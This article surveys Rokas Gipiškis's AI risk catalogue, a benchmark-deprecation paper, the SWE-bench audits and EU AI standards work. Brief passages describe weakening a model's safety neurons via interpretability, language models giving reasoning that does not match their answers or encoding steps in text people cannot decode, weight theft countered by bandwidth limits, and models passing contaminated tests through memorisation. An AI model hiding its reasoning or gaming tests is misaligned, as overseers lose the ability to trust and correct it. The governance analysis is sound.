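Gipiškis suggests in the dissertation that explanations may reveal bias, but the catalogue adds that someone can manipulate them to hide it. A manipulated explanation might cite only harmless attributes when the model also uses race or gender. An auditor therefore cannot treat an explanation that shows no bias as proof that a model is fair. One measure in the catalogue is concept learning, which tests whether a model relies on irrelevant or mistaken features. It might expose a fault like that of the segmentation network that recognised sky by the trees beside it.

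The catalogue also describes interpretability as a possible tool for attackers. Someone who finds the neurons that encode a model's safety features could weaken them. Mechanistic interpretability, which Gipiškis recommends for future work, tries to identify neurons of this kind.

Other entries deal with language models, which the dissertation's experiments did not cover. A model may write out its reasoning step by step and then give an answer that does not follow from it. It may also encode intermediate steps in ordinary-looking text that people cannot decode. As with saliency maps, a person can find the explanation convincing even when it does not reflect how the model reached its output.

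### Describing measures without prescribing them

Gipiškis and colleagues aimed to make each entry "descriptive without being prescriptive". They explain what a measure is, but not whether or when to use it. One entry, for example, covers hardware limits on data-centre connections. If outgoing connections are slow enough, stealing a model's weights takes so long that staff have time to notice. Copying one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Gipiškis and colleagues add that this works only if the limit covers every outgoing connection from every place that stores the weights.

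An engineer can learn from that condition how the measure can fail, but a standard would also have to specify which models need the limit, how slow the connection should be, and who checks it. Developers also have to make backups and move weights between sites, which a very strict limit would hinder. The catalogue's paragraph is technically useful to someone drafting a standard, but the requirement itself still has to be negotiated.

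This approach makes sense because JTC 21 writes standards by consensus, and experts who disagree about what the law should demand may still agree on how a bandwidth limit works. Regulators outside the EU can also use the same description with different rules. Gipiškis and his co-authors call the text neutral towards existing regulation, but they chose terms such as "general-purpose AI" and "systemic risk" to match the AI Act, and a British or American drafter might need to replace them.

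They do not always follow the rule. Pop-up messages that send users to reliable information are "best used" where the benefit outweighs the distraction. Where AI controls an aircraft's landing gear, a mechanical or hydraulic backup "must be present". Both statements are recommendations, though few people would object to them. A drafter who copied the second into a standard would create a requirement, perhaps unintentionally.

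The authors also warn readers not to treat the catalogue, or any list derived from it, as exhaustive. They mostly left out measures already covered by four international standards on AI risk and information security, so anyone using the catalogue alone would miss some established practices. The categories overlap and serve mainly to help readers search, though an appendix proposes a taxonomy.

The catalogue also doesn't rank the risks by likelihood or severity. Personalised advertising and help with biological weapons each get an entry, and the reader has to decide which deserves attention first. A ranking would conflict with the decision not to prescribe, because it would imply where a provider should spend its money. But without one, the catalogue is less useful to a small team, which could work through the whole checklist and still not know where to start.

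Some descriptions will also go out of date. The 2024 catalogue said that current systems did not significantly help malicious actors create weapons but showed "early signs" of doing so. That judgement was about the models of 2024, but a drafter could copy it into a standard that stays in force for years.

Gipiškis and his co-authors give their own views in the closing discussion, outside the catalogue itself. They think one of the greatest dangers in risk assessment is that a provider wrongly concludes it has done enough. Even if red teaming, in which people simulate attacks to find a model's weaknesses, finds nothing, the model may still be unsafe. Red teaming can also take hundreds of hours and delay a launch, so companies are tempted to move the staff to product work. Gipiškis and his co-authors want providers to have procedures for deciding whether to stop a deployment when a model fails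 basic risk assessments, even if this hurts them commercially.

They also ask regulators to leave room for different trade-offs. One small company might restrict who can use its model, while another might publish its model openly but severely limit its dangerous capabilities. For models without systemic risk, they accept that some measures would cost more than the small reduction in risk is worth. They suggest that public institutions could host free safety tests for companies that cannot afford their own. A small provider would still have to decide which measures it could reasonably skip, and the entries contain few figures on cost or effectiveness.

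## Work on benchmarks, use of the catalogue and current posts since 2025

### Why outdated benchmarks stay in use

The 2024 catalogue lists the leakage of test questions into training data as a risk source. In July 2025, Gipiškis and three co-authors addressed a related problem in *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025), which discusses how to decide that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is no longer fit for use. They use "deprecation" to mean no longer using a benchmark to evaluate current and future models. They wrote the paper for a workshop on technical AI governance at a machine-learning conference in Vancouver. Ayrton San Joaquin proposed the topic and led the project, Leon Staufer wrote most of the procedure, and Gipiškis developed the criteria.

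Developers and regulators use benchmark scores as evidence of whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but a flawed test can overstate or understate a model's capabilities. San Joaquin and colleagues think such tests remain in use mainly because of incentives. An AI company has little reason to abandon a test on which its model leads, since a new one would break the continuity of the rankings and cast doubt on earlier claims. The people who built the benchmark may want to protect their work and reputation. Some tests also remain in use because an influential early model made them famous, as AlexNet did for the image collection ImageNet. No regulator requires anyone to check whether a benchmark is still valid.

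### Seven criteria for retiring a test

| Criterion | What has gone wrong | Suggested deprecation |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Scores are close to the maximum, so further gains reveal little | Not specified |
| Contamination | Models have memorised test data | Often partial |
| Statistical bias | Unbalanced data lets a model score well by always giving the commonest answer | Often partial |
| Annotation errors | Too many of the reference answers are wrong | Depends on how many and how serious |
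| Task obsolescence | Models have effectively solved the task, or it no longer matters | Usually full |
| Invalidated assumptions | The test simplifies real use in a way that no longer holds | Usually full |
| Semantic drift | The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time | Not specified |

In a partial deprecation, the benchmark's maintainers keep the valid parts and repair or remove the rest, for example by deleting leaked questions or rebalancing the data. Full deprecation retires the whole benchmark, which San Joaquin and colleagues consider the usual choice when the task itself is wrong for the purpose. One of their examples is a test in which a model must find a single fact in a very long text. Many real applications require finding several facts and reasoning about them together, and correcting individual questions would not fix that mismatch.

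The paper sets no numerical thresholds. It compares the criteria to case law, with precedents and community norms gradually settling which tests should be withdrawn. In one of its examples, reviewers of MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed, but estimated the rate for the whole test at 6.49%. Few people would defend the virology part, but whether 6.49% is enough to withdraw all of MMLU is a matter of judgement, and two regulators could apply the same criterion and reach opposite decisions.

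### Assessment, reporting and notification

The procedure has three phases. During assessment, the responsible body follows the trend in scores, reads published criticism and consults the benchmark's users and developers, then decides whether and how far to deprecate the benchmark. It then publishes a report with the evidence, the affected version, a timetable, any alternatives and advice on interpreting old results. The report should still allow some uses of the old benchmark, such as research on benchmarks. Notification should go through the channels where the benchmark first appeared, with a visible mark like the retraction notice on a journal article.

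A benchmark's developers are the natural people to retire it because they know it best. But some benchmarks no longer have anyone maintaining them, so government agencies, industry groups and public-interest organisations can also use the procedure. Much of it comes from an earlier framework for retiring datasets. According to the paper, benchmarks should be easier to retire than datasets, because developers can run an existing model on the replacement without retraining it. This is only possible while the older models remain available.

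San Joaquin and colleagues propose that the EU's AI Office keep lists of deprecated tests for safety-critical capabilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons. The Office would review the benchmarks periodically, publish the reports and notify national authorities. Companies selling models in the EU would then have to update their model documentation by a deadline the Office sets. The proposal bases this role partly on the AI Act's provision for supplementing the benchmarks that help identify models with systemic risk. That basis is weak, since a power to supplement benchmarks does not obviously include a power to retire ones that other people have published.

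They also recommend making it a compliance requirement to avoid deprecated benchmarks, and suggest that blocking access to models tested on them would help retire the benchmarks faster. Blocking access would be a severe penalty for using a bad test, especially without agreed thresholds.

### What happened to SWE-bench

The paper includes two partly fictional reports on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. The model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. Hidden tests then check the model's fix.

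In one report, San Joaquin and colleagues describe an invented decision by an unnamed institution to partially deprecate the original version, announced in May 2025 and effective in November. They call the deprecation partial but declare all past results invalid for comparison, which makes it nearly a full one. The flaws the institution cites are real. When OpenAI had engineers review the tasks in 2024, they flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks in total.

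The report recommends switching to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI had selected to avoid these faults. In February 2026, three months after the fictional effective date, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and contamination. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. On contamination, every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for at least some tasks.

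These figures also roughly illustrate the saturation criterion, although San Joaquin and colleagues make no such claim about Verified. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500, so the highest fair score would be 83.6% if no model could pass them fairly. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left less than three points to gain. Models can exceed such a limit by using information memorized in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its written reasoning used the software's release notes to guess a parameter missing from the description.

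OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew that advice as well. Its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a separate panel of engineers counted 249. A model that scores 80.3% fails about 144 tasks, so even on the lower count it must pass at least 56 broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair can pass.

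The episode supports the paper's central argument that somebody has to retire bad tests deliberately. It fits less well with the paper's preference for partial deprecation when a benchmark is contaminated or has correctable errors, because OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified entirely, even though it was already a repaired version of SWE-bench. The hardest part was finding a sound alternative, which takes up only one line in the sample report.

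It also complicates the paper's account of incentives, because a leading AI company voluntarily gave up a prominent test. The Decoder, which mistakenly applied the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark, noted that the company may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can inflate the scores of its rivals, especially those with open models. Companies may therefore retire some tests too early and others too late, which is a good reason for outsiders to review the decision.

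San Joaquin and colleagues propose an appeals process for decisions made by governance bodies. The process would have a named contact and a deadline for replies, and developers could offer a partial repair instead of fully withdrawing a benchmark. A board of independent experts would add accountability. In one hypothetical case, a safety institute urgently deprecates a test of whether models can help make controlled chemicals, and tells the university group that developed it only afterwards. The group appeals and adds new compounds and data sources at the institute's request, and the institute then directs users to the improved version. The appeal works because both sides agree on what needs fixing. If they disagreed about whether the errors were serious enough to matter, the board would have no threshold for deciding.

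### Reception of the risk catalogue

The clearest documented use of the 2024 risk catalogue is in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025), a review led by researchers at MIT. The review collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into 23 groups. The catalogue supplied 83 of the measures, more than all but three of the other documents. The third draft of the EU's Code of Practice supplied 16.

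The reviewers call the 13 documents "foundational" and "widely discussed", but chose them without a systematic search. The catalogue's inclusion therefore shows that specialists knew and valued it, not that a company or regulator had used it. The review covers only measures and does not establish whether MIT's separate AI Risk Repository includes the catalogue's risk sources.

Saeri and colleagues single out the catalogue for linking risk sources to measures and suggest that others extend the approach. This description is somewhat generous, since the catalogue does not formally link the two.

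*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) builds on the MIT classification, so it uses the catalogue only indirectly. The paper criticises the classification for drawing entirely on published frameworks, an objection that also applies to the catalogue, and adds categories based on what organisations did after real AI incidents.

### The European risk standards in late 2026

JTC 21, the committee for which the AI Standards Lab first prepared text, has not yet finished its standard on AI risk management. The draft, prEN 18228, went out for comment on 7 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 March 2027, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management*, which reproduces part of it. The Finnish body SFS (2026) took comments until 9 July, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German consultation as 11 September to 11 November.

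The draft follows the usual process of safety engineering. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Each provider must therefore make the judgement that Gipiškis and his co-authors considered the hardest step.

An annex gives examples of hazards and the harms they could lead to. It is the part of the draft most like the catalogue, but the draft's foreword and introduction do not mention the catalogue. Similar content would be weak evidence of borrowing, because both documents draw on general safety engineering.

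Comments on the draft may not affect the first edition. CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional fast track for AI standards that lets them skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive, and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this route for prEN 18228, providers could be working for some time with a text that has known but uncorrected faults.

JTC 21 is preparing a separate risk checklist. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed it in July as a technical report under development, without a number. The AI Standards Lab had advertised for analysts to write "risk checklists" for the same committee, so the catalogue would be an obvious source. The data sheet does not name the checklist's authors or sources.

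Missing standards were one reason EU lawmakers postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The briefing dates the adoption of this amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, to 29 May 2026, whereas Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, places the Parliament's adoption in June. Raposo considers the changes mostly cosmetic and argues that the EU has gained time without fixing the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems.

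If JTC 21 keeps to its plan, providers will have about eight months between the publication of the risk standard and the first of these dates. The Commission will need part of that time to assess and cite the standard. By October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one published harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

The Commission had still not requested any standards for general-purpose models by then. Someone drafting a harmonised standard could use the catalogue's entries for high-risk systems built on such models, but most of the entries seem best suited to a standard for which no project exists yet.

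### Posts and publications

Gipiškis's most recent documented post is at Vilnius University. In July 2026, the staff page *Dr. Rokas Gipiškis* listed him as a researcher in the Cognitive Computing Group, where he had been a doctoral student. The page is not a full record of his work, and its list of talks ends in March 2023.

The benchmark paper of July 2025, the latest document to place him at the AI Standards Lab, lists both the lab and the Vilnius institute as his affiliations and gives a university e-mail address for correspondence. The authors did most of the work at the lab, which by then was also supported by the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Whether he still worked there in 2026 is not documented.

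Gipiškis's dissertation also lists a co-authored 2025 report on industry practice and the Code of Practice. The benchmark paper is his latest known publication.
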